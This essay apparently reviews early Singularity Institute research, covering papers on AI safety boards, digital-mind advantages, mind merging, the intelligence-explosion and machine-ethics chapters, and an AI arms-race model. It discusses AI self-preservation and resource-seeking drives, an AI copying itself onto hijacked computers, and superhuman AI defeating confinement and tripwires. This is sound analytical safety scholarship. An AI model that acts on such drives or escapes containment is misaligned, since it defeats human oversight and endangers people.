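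Their "grand challenge" for the field was to design a safety mechanism that would still work after thousands of generations of self-improvement, ideally with each version proving that the next is safe. They admitted this might be impossible. One obstacle is Löb's theorem, a result in logic implying that a consistent formal system cannot in general prove its own soundness. This was not a problem in cousin_it's post, because a human reader could assume from outside the system that S was sound, but a self-improving AI would have to trust its own reasoning, and its successor's, from the inside.

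Yampolskiy and Fox also called AGI research without careful safety design unethical. They wanted expert boards, like those that vet medical experiments, to review AI projects and to supervise, defund or ban the ones that might lead to AGI. A LessWrong reader asked who would make sure the boards were trustworthy, and warned that regulation might let somebody else take the lead. The paper partly answers this with the example of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on safety rules for recombinant DNA. Scientists have largely kept those rules, despite the temptation to get ahead by breaking them. But the biologists could name the experiments they feared, such as cloning pathogens, while an AI board would have to judge in advance which projects might lead to AGI, and Yampolskiy and Fox did not explain how.

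### Sotala's two papers

Both of Sotala's papers appeared in the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness* in 2012. In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala asked what a mind running on a computer could do that a human could not. Such a mind might be an AGI or an upload, which is a human mind copied into software.

Some of the advantages come from hardware. A mind that ran 10% faster than its rivals would gain more than a month every year. Adding processors helps only to a limited extent, because some steps must wait for others. If 90% of a task can run in parallel, a thousand processors finish it less than ten times as fast as one. Better algorithms may matter more than either. Between 1988 and 2003, performance on one standard planning problem improved about 43 million-fold, with hardware contributing a factor of 1,000 and algorithms a factor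 of 43,000. A digital mind might improve its own algorithms in this way. It might also avoid boredom and many human biases, and cooperate perfectly with its own copies, whereas groups of people suffer from members who leave the work to others.

Sotala put a number on the danger of a digital mind copying itself onto hijacked computers. The largest networks of such computers had about 350,000 machines. If home computers became a hundred times faster, and a mind needed 10¹³ operations per second, a mind that could hack as well as the best criminals of 2012 could run about 12,000 copies of itself. This result depends almost entirely on the 10¹³ figure. Sotala also cited an estimate that an upload would need at least 10¹⁸ operations per second, and at that rate the whole network could not run even one at full speed, so 12,000 is at most a guess about efficient AGIs.

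Sotala concluded that the size of these advantages depends on how fast hardware improves and how easy minds are to modify, and left both questions open. He also thought people had perhaps paid too much attention to the scenario in which an AI becomes superintelligent within hours or weeks, since digital minds that stayed weak for years could still become dangerous after a single breakthrough. This is probably the most useful point in the paper, because it means the case for concern doesn't depend on the most disputed forecast.

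The other paper, Sotala and Valpola's *Coalescing Minds* (2012), is more speculative. Harri Valpola was a computer scientist at Aalto University in Finland. They proposed that people might one day join their minds through an "exocortex", an artificial extension that the brain gradually learns to use as part of itself. Their argument rests on three assumptions:

- The whole cortex uses roughly one method of processing information. When experimenters rerouted signals from the eyes to the part of a young animal's brain that normally handles sound, it learned to represent images.
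- Attention arises from competition between brain areas, in which an exocortex could take part.
- Memories already move between areas, so they could move into the exocortex too.

Once linked, two people could share knowledge without explaining it. An economist and a physicist might notice a connection between their fields that neither would have spotted alone. Sotala and Valpola thought it possible that uploads willing to merge would outcompete the rest, and that many people might then eventually stop caring about keeping a separate identity. They also asked whether forcing someone to merge would be murder, and whether a merged mind would have to honor its members' contracts.

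The engineering is the paper's weak point. About 200 million nerve fibres join the two halves of a brain, and Sotala and Valpola thought that linking two people would take at least millions of connections. The implant they cited for controlling a robotic hand had 96 electrodes. They called the gap "merely one of scaling up", which is hard to accept for a factor of ten thousand or more. LessWrong readers who saw a draft found the neuroscience simplified and the tone too optimistic. Sotala and Valpola added a section on other routes and more evidence from existing implants, and acknowledged that they were skipping most of the practical details.

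### What affiliation added

SI's support for associates had little to do with any of this work. The one material benefit it offered was conference travel, and a blog post and three journal articles need none. (It may have mattered more for the papers that associates gave at conferences.)

The dates also support this. The halting-oracle post came out soon after cousin_it joined, but Nesov had worked out the chicken rule in April 2011, and applied it to the oracle after cousin_it raised the idea in discussion. cousin_it did the work outside office hours at Google and did not want a salary from SI. The only effect of the appointment that cousin_it mentioned was having a reason to be a little more careful, to avoid discrediting SI with "stupid math mistakes in public".

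The *Topoi* article expands a conference paper that Yampolskiy published alone in 2011. Sotala was preparing both of his papers for a 1 October 2011 deadline, about six months before SI announced him as an associate. The January 2012 manuscript of *Coalescing Minds* does not list SI among the authors' affiliations.

SI's people and the community around them did have some influence on these papers. Yampolskiy had once been a visiting fellow. Fox had written a paper with Shulman in 2010 arguing that superintelligence does not imply benevolence, and the *Topoi* article relies on it. Salamon and Helm commented on Sotala's *Relative advantages of uploads, artificial general intelligences, and other digital minds*, and Helm and Nesov on the paper about merging. Sotala had also posted a draft of *Relative advantages* on LessWrong, where one reader found it short of substance and advised citing the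 philosopher David Chalmers instead of Yudkowsky for an academic audience. The published version cites both. Without SI and LessWrong, some of these papers might have been worse or might not have existed, but making their authors associates probably changed very little.

The papers did carry SI's name. Dewey designed a new template for SI's research publications in December 2011, and the version of Sotala's paper that SI later issued in its own format lists him as both a research associate and a member of the University of Helsinki. The University of Louisville's record of the *Topoi* article gives SI as Fox's only affiliation. Some credit also went to SI's subject, if not to SI itself. In February 2013 the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, an American think tank, ran a two-part discussion of Sotala's case that AIs might have a decisive advantage over humans. But its readers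 were already interested in such questions, so this is little evidence of what academics in general thought.

### Remote researchers and visiting fellows

SI gave its remote researchers, who were paid, unlike the associates, the job of moving its older papers into Dewey's template. Muehlhauser advertised on LessWrong for people who could search a scientific literature, criticise the studies and summarise them. Pay started at $14 an hour, for at least 20 hours a week, and would rise if the work was good. Someone working the minimum hours would earn about $14,500 a year, well under half of SI's lowest full-time salary. Researchers could work from home at any hour, and SI did not care about their age or credentials. They reported their own hours, which SI could check against the work in their shared documents.

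As a test, applicants had to review what was known about changing habits, information SI wanted for its rationality teaching. Muehlhauser later decided this test took too long and had screened out capable people, so he replaced it with a shorter one. He had hired a few researchers by then but needed more, and was still taking applications in December 2012.

Besides reformatting papers, the remote researchers collected past predictions about AI, which a published study later used, and summarised research on heuristics and biases. SI clearly caused this work, since few people would reformat another organisation's old papers without being paid. But little of it was meant for publication. The advertisement promised that the results would not vanish into a "journal abyss", because SI needed them for upcoming decisions. The new template made SI's existing papers look more professional but did not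 add to their arguments.

SI also revived its visiting fellows programme in January 2012. The old version, which Murray ran until he left in 2011, had hosted many people at once. SI covered their room, board and, if necessary, airfare, but offered no other stipend, according to Anna Salamon's *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*. MIRI reported that SI would now take only one or two fellows at a time and agree the length of each visit separately. The fellow for the last week of January was Jake Nebel, a philosophy undergraduate at Princeton. A week was too short to expect a paper, but it let SI get to know a possible recruit.

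## Chapters for the Springer volume "Singularity Hypotheses"

While SI's associates were writing for journals, its staff were writing chapters for an academic book, *Singularity Hypotheses*. Its twenty chapters discussed the "technological singularity", the idea that AI or enhanced humans might soon transform civilisation beyond recognition. The editors were Amnon Eden, a computer scientist at the University of Essex, and the philosophers James Moor (Dartmouth College), Johnny Søraker (University of Twente) and Eric Steinhart (William Paterson University). Springer published the book in a series for educated non-specialists on open scientific problems.

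The editors thought scientists could not take the subject seriously until someone turned it into a "coherent and falsifiable conjecture". They gave contributors fifteen questions, including what conditions an intelligence explosion would need and how likely one was. They also gave a quarter of the book's parts to sceptics, and followed most of the chapters with short replies, mostly by other writers on the subject.

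Authors could respond to an open call for essays, which the Lifeboat Foundation posted online. Someone also posted it on LessWrong under the title *singularity nonfiction compilation to be written*. Abstracts were due by 15 January 2011 and essays of around 7,000 words by 30 September. The volume was to be peer-reviewed, and Muehlhauser and his coauthors thanked anonymous reviewers in both of their chapters.

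This suited an institute whose researchers had no academic posts. Muehlhauser had complained that journals were averse to novelty, but these editors wanted essays on SI's own subject, so SI didn't have to convince them that the subject deserved space. Book chapters were also the form SI knew best, since they made up three of its five earlier peer-reviewed publications. But a book about the singularity attracts authors, and probably reviewers, who already think the topic worth discussing. Acceptance is therefore weaker evidence of quality than acceptance by a general journal of philosophy or AI. The printed replies partly make up for this, because they show readers the kind of objection that reviewers usually make in private.

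SI's people wrote four of the twenty chapters. Muehlhauser wrote one with Salamon and another with Helm. Yampolskiy and Fox wrote a third, and Yudkowsky contributed "Friendly Artificial Intelligence", on how radically artificial minds might differ from human ones. Abstracts were due seven months before SI released its strategic plan and three months before Muehlhauser arrived, so the plan did not create the opportunity.

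### Muehlhauser and Salamon on the intelligence explosion

"Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" was the most important of the four for SI's reputation. Muehlhauser's view was that it put SI's reasoning into mainstream academic form, and Karnofsky treated it in 2012 as the best statement of SI's case. Muehlhauser and Salamon defended three claims:

- There is a substantial chance that people will create human-level AI before 2100.
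- If they do, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow through an intelligence explosion.
- An uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would benefit them enormously.

They began by saying that their argument did not depend on computers continuing to get faster at the same rate, or on machines being conscious. They defined intelligence as how well an agent achieves its goals across many areas, divided by the resources it uses. They used "AI" to mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), which excluded Watson, the IBM computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, because it could handle only a narrow range of problems.

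They found no method they trusted for forecasting when AI would arrive. Experts predict little better than laypeople. Hardware trends are little help in predicting when anyone will write the software, except perhaps for whole brain emulation, which would copy software that evolution has already produced. They also tried a simple model in which the toss of a coin with unknown weighting decides each year whether AI arrives. The tosses start in 1956, when serious work on AI began with the Dartmouth conference, so by 2012 the coin had come up "no AI" 56 times. The table shows how likely that run is for different weightings.

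| Chance of AI in any year | Chance of 56 years without it |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 10⁵⁶ |
| 10% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 57% |
| 0.5% (an average wait of 200 years) | 76% |
| 1 in 2 million | over 99.99% |

The run of years without AI is strong evidence that AI was not about to arrive in 2012, but it barely helps distinguish a wait of 200 years from one of two million. Muehlhauser and Salamon offered the model only as a starting point and warned that the answer depends on when the tosses begin, but they did not say how much. Laplace's rule, which they cited, assumes that every weighting of the coin is equally likely at the outset. Under that assumption, the chance of AI by 2100 is about 61% if the tosses begin in 1956, and about 95% if they begin with the first AGI conference in 2008, another starting point they mentioned.

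They then listed things that might slow progress or speed it up. Moore's law might end, the easy discoveries might run out, society might collapse, or people might decide not to build AI at all. Cheaper hardware, larger datasets, more scientists, and the rewards for building AI first might speed progress up. Better algorithms could also help a great deal. In 2003, for example, a chess program matched the 1997 performance of IBM's Deep Blue with a hundredth of the computing power.

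Muehlhauser and Salamon also thought that theory was further along than most people realised. AIXI, the mathematical description of a maximally intelligent agent, cannot run on any real computer, but a simplified version had learned to play Pac-Man by trial and error. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who also wrote a chapter for the book, had designed a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change would be useful. These results suggest that general intelligence can be described mathematically, but they don't show when anyone will have enough computing power to run it.

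They concluded that nobody should be 90% confident either that AI would arrive by 2100 or that it would not. They called this reasonable but not scientific. It seems a sensible reading of poor evidence, but it is compatible with almost any outcome, and the editors had asked for something falsifiable.

The case for superhuman AI starts with the advantages of software over brains, many of which Sotala had also listed. A computer doesn't have to fit inside a skull and could fill a warehouse. Neurons fire so slowly that the brain cannot quickly do anything that takes more than about 100 steps in sequence. If one AI becomes 10% better at earning money, its owner can replace all the others with copies of it, whereas each person has to learn a new skill separately.

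They drew on an argument from Bostrom and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who also contributed to the book, to explain why an AI able to improve itself would have reason to do so. Almost any final goal gives an AI reason to preserve itself, keep its goal unchanged, become more intelligent and acquire resources, because all of these help it achieve the goal. An AI better than people at designing AI would therefore begin improving itself, which would start the explosion.

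Progress might look slow until shortly before this happened. Suppose an AI does its share of the design work almost instantly, and people do the rest at their usual pace. If the AI's share rises from 50% to 51%, the people's share falls to 49% and the work goes about 2% faster. If the AI's share rises from 98% to 99%, the people's share halves and the work goes twice as fast. At 100%, people no longer slow the work at all.

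Muehlhauser and Salamon also answered a technical objection. Chalmers had argued in 2010 that an intelligence explosion would follow if people made AI by an "extendible" method, one that is easy to improve. The computer scientist Drew McDermott replied that no such method exists unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve, which most experts doubt. Muehlhauser and Salamon doubted it too. But McDermott's definition required each new program to solve every problem of a given size in a very hard class, and an explosion requires only that programs become much better than humans. This is a good answer, but it doesn't show how quickly AI would improve. They left that open, along with whether one AI or several would become dominant.

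The danger comes from the same list of goals. An AI that seeks resources may take apart things people value, including people, and greater intelligence will not make its goals kinder. Muehlhauser and Salamon were inconsistent about how likely this was. They wrote in their summary that an uncontrolled explosion "could" destroy everything of value, but later called human extinction the default outcome. The stronger claim also requires that most goals people might give an AI would be fatal if it pursued them to the limit. They relied mainly on Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and on Muehlhauser's chapter with Helm, for this premise.

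They dealt with other safety measures only briefly. Confinement and tripwires, the kind of tool Tallinn had wanted, would pit human intelligence against a superhuman one. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had proposed a "Nanny AI" to hold off the singularity while people decided what they wanted, but they suspected that building one would be nearly as hard as building a Friendly AI. An "Oracle AI" that only answers questions had its own dangers, and another team might soon build something less restricted. Karnofsky and Tallinn had argued at length about Oracle AI the year before, and a sceptical donor would have wanted more than a few lines on it.

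"Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" recommended "differential intellectual progress", which means keeping work on AI safety ahead of work on AI capability. Bostrom had proposed a similar idea for technologies in 2002, and the paper extended it to philosophy and mathematics, including decision theory. The recommendation closely resembled SI's own programme. The paper did not say how much safety work would be enough or who else should do it.

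Little of the argument was new. They called the chapter a brief review, referred readers to Chalmers and Bostrom for fuller ones, and took their definition of intelligence from Yudkowsky. They added mostly the survey of forecasting methods, the reply to McDermott and the broader version of Bostrom's proposal. The presentation had changed much more. References take up eight of the 26 pages, and the chapter uses little of the private vocabulary that Muehlhauser had criticised in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. His description of the chapter as SI's reasoning in academic form is therefore fair.

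### Robin Hanson's reply

Hanson, the economist who thought humans need only care whether robots obey the law, wrote the reply to this chapter. He argued that the dangers it described had little to do with AI. Human power has grown ever faster over history, and values have changed faster whenever power grew faster. Older generations therefore see more change in their lifetimes, and increasingly share the world with powerful descendants whose values they dislike. Hanson quoted the chapter's warning about machines with the word "descendants" substituted for the machines.

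Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted to guarantee that values would be passed on, which parents have always tried to do with modest success. Hanson compared them to political totalitarians who sacrifice economic growth to keep control. Their plan would also require either that every team building AI agree on good values or that the first successful team stop all the others. He doubted that this was feasible and feared the concentration of power it would require, but conceded that it belonged among the options.

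Muehlhauser and Salamon had part of an answer in a footnote replying to a similar objection that Hanson had made to Chalmers. They wrote that earlier conflicts between generations had not threatened the whole human species. This is true, but it does not explain why AI should be different. A better explanation is that children have human brains and a human upbringing, which keep their values within fairly narrow limits, while an AI could have almost any goal. The chapter contains the material for this argument, but Muehlhauser and Salamon did not use it against Hanson.

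They had no answer to the concern about concentrated power. They wrote that a Friendly AI with enough of a lead could permanently prevent anyone from creating an unsafe one, which is the sort of control that alarmed Hanson. Accepting that control might be worthwhile if the danger is as great as they thought, but they did not argue for this or discuss who would choose the AI's values.

Hanson seems to have been working from an earlier draft. In the passage he quoted, people could not negotiate with machines because they would have nothing to offer that machines could not produce more effectively. The printed chapter replaces this reason with a comparison to chimpanzees and dolphins. The change was wise, because trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything. A lawyer who types faster than any typist may still hire one. But the new wording does not resolve either of Hanson's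 main objections.

### Muehlhauser and Helm on machine ethics

If an AI will keep whatever goals it starts with, someone has to choose them well. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, argued that nobody yet knew how to do this. (The chapter's title in the book is "The Singularity and Machine Ethics", and MIRI issued its own version with minor changes.) They used the term "machine superoptimizer" for a machine that is extremely good at achieving its goals, whatever those are, because people associate the word "intelligence" with virtues such as honesty and modesty.

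In their main thought experiment, an unstoppable genie announces that it will return in fifty years, when someone must give it a consistent set of moral principles to enforce throughout the universe until the end of time. They called it the Golem Genie, after the creature in Jewish folklore that does exactly as it is told. It is powerful enough to use methods that nobody expects, and it lacks the common sense to infer what people meant.

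If the instruction is to maximise pleasure, the genie turns everything it can reach into copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasant possible experience for ever. This would produce more pleasure from the available matter than making existing people happier.

If the genie is instead asked to satisfy human desires, it could build a worldwide utopia, but some desires would always go unmet because people's desires are inconsistent and conflict with other people's. So it rewires every brain to make people want only to lie quietly on the ground, which satisfies every desire with little effort. Chalmers had already warned of an AI that fulfils our values by changing them.

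Other instructions go wrong too:

- **Minimise human suffering.** The genie painlessly kills everyone.
- **Never harm a human.** If the rule is separate from a machine's goals, the machine will find a way round it, as Yampolskiy and Fox warned of Asimov's laws. If the rule is one of the goals, someone has to define "harm" and "human" exactly. Defining harm as pain leads back to the problems with pleasure.
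- **Learn ethics from examples.** The machine may learn the wrong lesson. In a well-known story, the army trained a neural network to spot tanks in a forest, and it learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones, because the photographs with tanks came from a sunny day.

Muehlhauser and Helm admitted they could not show that every moral theory fails, and listed thirteen they had no room to discuss. Their thought experiment also favours their conclusion, because a genie that enforces principles everywhere turns any theory into something to maximise. Some theories mainly tell an agent what not to do itself. If someone could define force, a genie that only had to avoid using it would not remake the universe, though it might not do much good either. The argument therefore works best against theories that call for as much as possible of one good thing.

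They drew further evidence from psychology. In one experiment, men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the researchers sometimes secretly handed them the other one. Most did not notice and readily explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. Brain research suggests that habit and deliberate planning use different systems, which can value the same thing differently. If people do not know what they want, they cannot simply write it down for a machine.

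Muehlhauser and Helm therefore suggested aiming at what people would want if they knew more and had the desires they wished to have. For instance, someone may want cake but wish that she didn't. Philosophers such as Richard Brandt and Peter Railton had defended theories of this kind for decades, and Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* presents another. Muehlhauser had wanted SI to put that paper into ordinary philosophical terms, and he and Helm did some of this in the chapter. They also called its provision about people having grown up together for longer, which Muehlhauser had objected to in 2011, "especially vulnerable".

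Extrapolating people's values would leave room for moral progress and might remove contradictions from them. But it also replaces the desires people have with different ones, as the genie did. Here, though, people are supposed to approve of the process, so the proposal depends on working out what they would approve of. Muehlhauser and Helm left this open, along with whose values to extrapolate and how far different people's values would converge.

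Muehlhauser and Helm made one concrete suggestion, which built on algorithms by the computer scientists Thomas Nielsen and Finn Jensen. The algorithms infer a person's utility function from inconsistent choices by treating the inconsistencies as random errors. Muehlhauser and Helm proposed treating them instead as interference from the habit system. Neuroscience might learn to predict that interference, which would make it possible to recover the values of the deliberate system. This proposal was specific enough to test, and it was the most original part of the chapter, since the claim that human values are complex and the idea of extrapolating them were both Yudkowsky's. At best it would reveal what people value now, so they called it only a preliminary step.

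In the printed reply, the philosopher Jordi Vallverdú accepted the term "superoptimizer" but rejected everything the chapter said about ethics. He argued that there are no true values to find, because every community has its own moral code, based on prejudice and opinion. This objection only partly applies, since Muehlhauser and Helm set aside whether morality is objective and looked for what people would want on reflection. But it is a real difficulty for their hope that people's values would converge.

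Vallverdú also argued that feelings and ethics depend on the body, so machines with different bodies would develop their own ethics. If that is right, the problem is worse than Muehlhauser and Helm supposed, because a machine might not adopt human values even if given a perfect description of them.

### Yampolskiy and Fox on non-human minds

The third chapter, "Artificial General Intelligence and the Human Mental Model", comes closest to answering Hanson. Yampolskiy and Fox argued that people wrongly expect a powerful AI to have a mind like theirs. Human minds are alike because sexual reproduction works only between creatures with similar genes. An AI would not have that constraint, so it need not have a single body, human biases, or any wish to survive for its own sake.

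Yampolskiy and Fox gave evolution and markets as examples of powerful optimisers without human minds. Evolution has produced living things far beyond the skill of any engineer, with no awareness or foresight. They granted that neither example is a true superintelligence or can turn to an arbitrary new problem as a person can. The examples therefore show that something can be good at reaching a goal without being like a person, but they don't show what a general intelligence would be like. Yampolskiy and Fox took the picture of a vast space of possible minds, with humans in one small corner, from Yudkowsky and adapted one of his diagrams to illustrate it. They mainly added a survey of other writers' classifications of minds and a call for a "Copernican revolution" in cognitive science, which would stop treating the human mind as the standard. The editors printed no reply to the chapter.

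### When the book appeared

*Singularity Hypotheses* has a 2012 copyright, but Springer lists the electronic edition as published on 3 April 2013 and the hardcover on 13 April. The affiliations in the chapters support the later date. Muehlhauser, Salamon and Helm are listed under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a name SI took only in early 2013, though Fox is still listed under the old name. SI was therefore right when it later listed the chapters as forthcoming in 2013.

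The book came out eighteen months after the deadline for essays. Muehlhauser had complained of similar delays at journals, so writing for a book had saved SI little or no time. Muehlhauser and Salamon had last checked several of their online sources in March 2012, and their survey of the evidence was about a year old by publication.

Springer's page also carries an endorsement from Marcus Hutter, the inventor of AIXI, who wrote that the singularity had finally become an acceptable topic for scientists and philosophers. Hutter had commented on Muehlhauser and Salamon's draft. Nazaretyan's (2014) review of *Singularity Hypotheses* in *Minds and Machines* was a more independent sign of attention. Muehlhauser had told Yudkowsky that AGI researchers read that journal.

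## Papers written with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute

The Springer editors wanted essays on SI's own subject, but ordinary journals did not. SI could get into those journals by writing with people who already had academic posts. Muehlhauser had argued in *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals* that this was easier than meeting academia's many requirements alone. Bostrom, the director of FHI, was the obvious partner. He was an Oxford professor with some 200 publications, shared SI's concerns, and knew what reviewers would accept.

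### Carl Shulman's part

Carl Shulman did most of this work, and he had started before SI put him on its research staff. He was already looking for academic venues in February 2011, when Karnofsky's notes did not list him as a full-time employee. Issa Rice's *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* lists eight papers by him from 2009 and 2010, none of them in a journal. Five were for conferences, including one with Anders Sandberg of FHI, and SI published the other three itself.

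In April 2011 a LessWrong reader pointed out that if Shulman was a coauthor, SI was publishing in mainstream journals after all. The reply was that his influence had so far usually been credited only in the acknowledgements, which did not add to SI's publication record.

By September 2011, when SI hired Shulman, this was changing. Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, listed two of Shulman's papers with Oxford researchers as forthcoming, one with Bostrom on evolution and one with Stuart Armstrong on arms races. The argument of the evolution paper predated Shulman's appointment, since he and Bostrom thanked audiences in Australia who had heard it in 2010, at least eight months before he joined the staff. A salary may have helped him finish the paper. According to MIRI, he was still working on both papers in December 2011. In February 2012 MIRI reported that he and Bostrom had sent the final version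 of the evolution paper to the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in January, and the journal published it later that year.

### Does evolution show that AI is feasible?

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) examined two versions of an argument made by the philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Both had argued that because blind evolution produced human intelligence, human engineers should be able to do the same before long. Moravec compared this to flight, which birds and bats had shown to be possible before anyone built an aeroplane.

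In one version, engineers would repeat evolution inside a computer, and Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing power this would take. The world has about 10¹⁹ insects, and if each has as many neurons as a fruit fly (100,000), that makes 10²⁴ neurons. Other animals bring the total to perhaps 10²⁵. Simulating a billion years of these neurons' activity in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how much detail each neuron requires. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10¹⁶. Computers were improving tenfold every 6.7 years, so Shulman and Bostrom concluded that even another century of progress would not be enough.

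The bottom of Shulman and Bostrom's range looks too low. The least demanding simulation they described needs at least one operation per second for each neuron, which makes the minimum 10³⁴, not 10³¹. This correction strengthens their conclusion, because a century of progress would almost reach 10³¹ but would fall well short of 10³⁴. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, such as selection for better immune systems, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would reduce the computation required by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵. They therefore put little weight on this version.

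The other version is that if a blind process found intelligence, the problem cannot be extremely hard, so clever engineers will probably solve it by some unspecified method. But this assumes that evolution did not need extraordinary luck. Whether most planets with life go on to produce human-level intelligence or only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does, anyone who wonders about this lives on a planet where evolution succeeded. Our existence therefore seems to be no evidence of how hard it was. Shulman and Bostrom called this an observation selection effect.

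Whether it really tells us nothing depends on how people should reason from the fact that they exist. Philosophers disagree about this, and Shulman and Bostrom considered the two leading rules:

- **The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA).** Reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers in some group, such as all intelligent beings.
- **The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA).** Also treat the fact that you exist as evidence for theories on which there are many observers.

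They illustrated the difference with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin. On heads he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. On tails he creates a thousand people, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know all this and wake up in one of the rooms. The table shows the probability you should assign to heads.

| | SSA alone | SSA and SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Before you see your room number | 1/2 | 1/101 |
| After you learn that it is 10 or lower | 100/101 | 1/2 |

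With SSA alone, a low room number is strong evidence for heads, because everyone has one if the coin lands heads, but only 1% of people do if it lands tails. With SIA added, you start by thinking tails is a hundred times as likely as heads, because tails creates a hundred times as many people. The low number then cancels this out.

Suppose that 1,000 planets have life, and that two cases are equally likely: intelligence arises on all of them, or on only one. With SSA alone the odds stay even, because in both cases every intelligent observer finds that evolution succeeded on its planet. With SIA the odds become 1,000 to 1 in favour of easy evolution, because the easy case produces 1,000 times as many civilisations. If the hard case is as extreme as one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, SIA outweighs any evidence from biology. Shulman and Bostrom wrote that a believer in SIA should happily bet ten billion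 dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard to evolve, even if everything else suggested that it was.

They recognised that many people would object to learning so much about biology from almost no observation. SIA also has the stranger consequence that anyone who gives any chance to the world containing infinitely many observers like us must become certain that it does. So they also asked what someone who accepts only SSA can learn. Such a person can learn only from events that were not necessary for humans to exist.

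Animal intelligence is one source of evidence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses still evolved good memories and tool use, and crows and elephants did so separately. A crow called Betty, for example, bent a straight wire into a hook to fetch a bucket of food. Humans could have evolved without any of this, so getting from the worm to a clever animal probably did not take extraordinary luck. But nervous systems evolved only once, and no other animal has reached the human level. In slides for a talk on the same argument, hosted by MIRI, Shulman set out three remaining possibilities: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily, the last step from clever animals to humans is hard, or the common ancestor happened to have a brain that was unusually easy to extend.

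Timing also gives evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Robin Hanson had compared evolution to someone with one hour to pick a series of locks by trial and error. Most people would fail, but the few who succeeded would spend about the same time on every hard lock, however hard it was, because anyone who took longer would run out of time. They would also have about that much time left at the end, so the time left helps to estimate the number of hard locks. Earth probably has about a billion habitable years left out of five or six billion. Hanson calculated that if there had been seven hard steps, only 21% of the planets that produce intelligence would have done so as early as Earth did. Hundreds of hard steps are therefore very unlikely, and there has probably been at most one since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated. The physicist Brandon Carter had drawn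 a less encouraging conclusion from the same dates, arguing that if intelligence usually evolved quickly, we would expect to find ourselves much earlier in Earth's history.

Shulman and Bostrom concluded that SIA strongly supports the claim that intelligence was not too hard to evolve, while SSA gives a mixed picture and "perhaps moderate support". This seems right, although the lock argument limits only the number of lucky steps, so a single step could still have been almost impossible. They also answered only one objection. The argument still depends on the premise that engineers can achieve what evolution achieved without great luck, and Shulman and Bostrom said that support for this would have to come from elsewhere.

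The narrow question probably helped the paper as academic work. A philosopher could assess it without accepting any of SI's beliefs about intelligence explosions, and, unlike most of the Springer chapters, it added to the argument it discussed. However, the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* was a friendly venue, since it had published Chalmers's own long paper on the singularity in 2010.

### The arms-race model

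The paper with Armstrong took much longer. Shulman had presented a forerunner, "Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions", at a European conference in July 2009. According to SI's reports for December 2011 and January 2012, he was working with Armstrong on "Arms Races and Intelligence Explosions". FHI released the paper as a technical report in October 2013, with Bostrom as a third author and a new title, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013). The journal *AI & Society* received it in April 2015 and published it in May 2016, more than four and a half years after Muehlhauser had called it forthcoming. MIRI says Shulman contributed while he was a research fellow. The published model may, however, differ a good deal from the 2011 draft.

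In the model, several teams race to build the first AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. It has four main ingredients:

- **Capability** is how good a team is at building AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.
- **Safety level** is a number from 0 to 1 that each team chooses. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety level, builds its AI first. Its safety level is then the chance that the AI works, and otherwise there is a disaster.
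- **Enmity** is how much a team minds losing. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus the enmity if a rival's AI works. At enmity 0 it does not care who wins. At enmity 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
- **Information** is what the teams know before they choose: nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's.

Armstrong and his coauthors looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. For example, two teams might have a maximum capability of 1 and an enmity of 1. Team A might happen to have a capability of 0.8 and team B 0.5.

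If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, each thinks it has an even chance of winning. Cutting safety by one percentage point raises that chance by one point, and the value of winning equals the team's safety level. But in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, the cut makes its AI one point more likely to fail. The gain and the loss balance when both teams choose a safety level of 0.5. A wins, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

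If each team knows only its own capability, then in equilibrium each chooses a safety level equal to half its capability. A chooses 0.4 and B chooses 0.25. A still wins, but the chance of disaster is now 60%.

If both capabilities are public, B knows that it is behind and can threaten to drop all precautions, which would give it a score of 0.5. A has to lower its own safety level to 0.3 to keep B from overtaking, so the chance of disaster rises to 70%. If enmity fell to 0.5, A could keep its safety level at 0.6, because B could win only by cutting its own below 0.3 and would do just as well by letting A finish.

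These figures are for one pair of capabilities. The formulas in the report give the average chance of disaster for two teams over all possible pairs:

| Maximum capability (µ) | Enmity | No information | Own capability only | Everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The race is always safest when teams know no one's capabilities, not even their own, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Once teams know their own capabilities, learning about their rivals' usually makes the race more dangerous, but it can make it safer when enmity and the importance of skill are both low, as in the second row. When teams know only their own capabilities, only weak teams take large risks, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. When all capabilities are public, even a strong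 team takes large risks if a rival is close behind. As skill becomes more important, having a close rival becomes more common than every team being weak.

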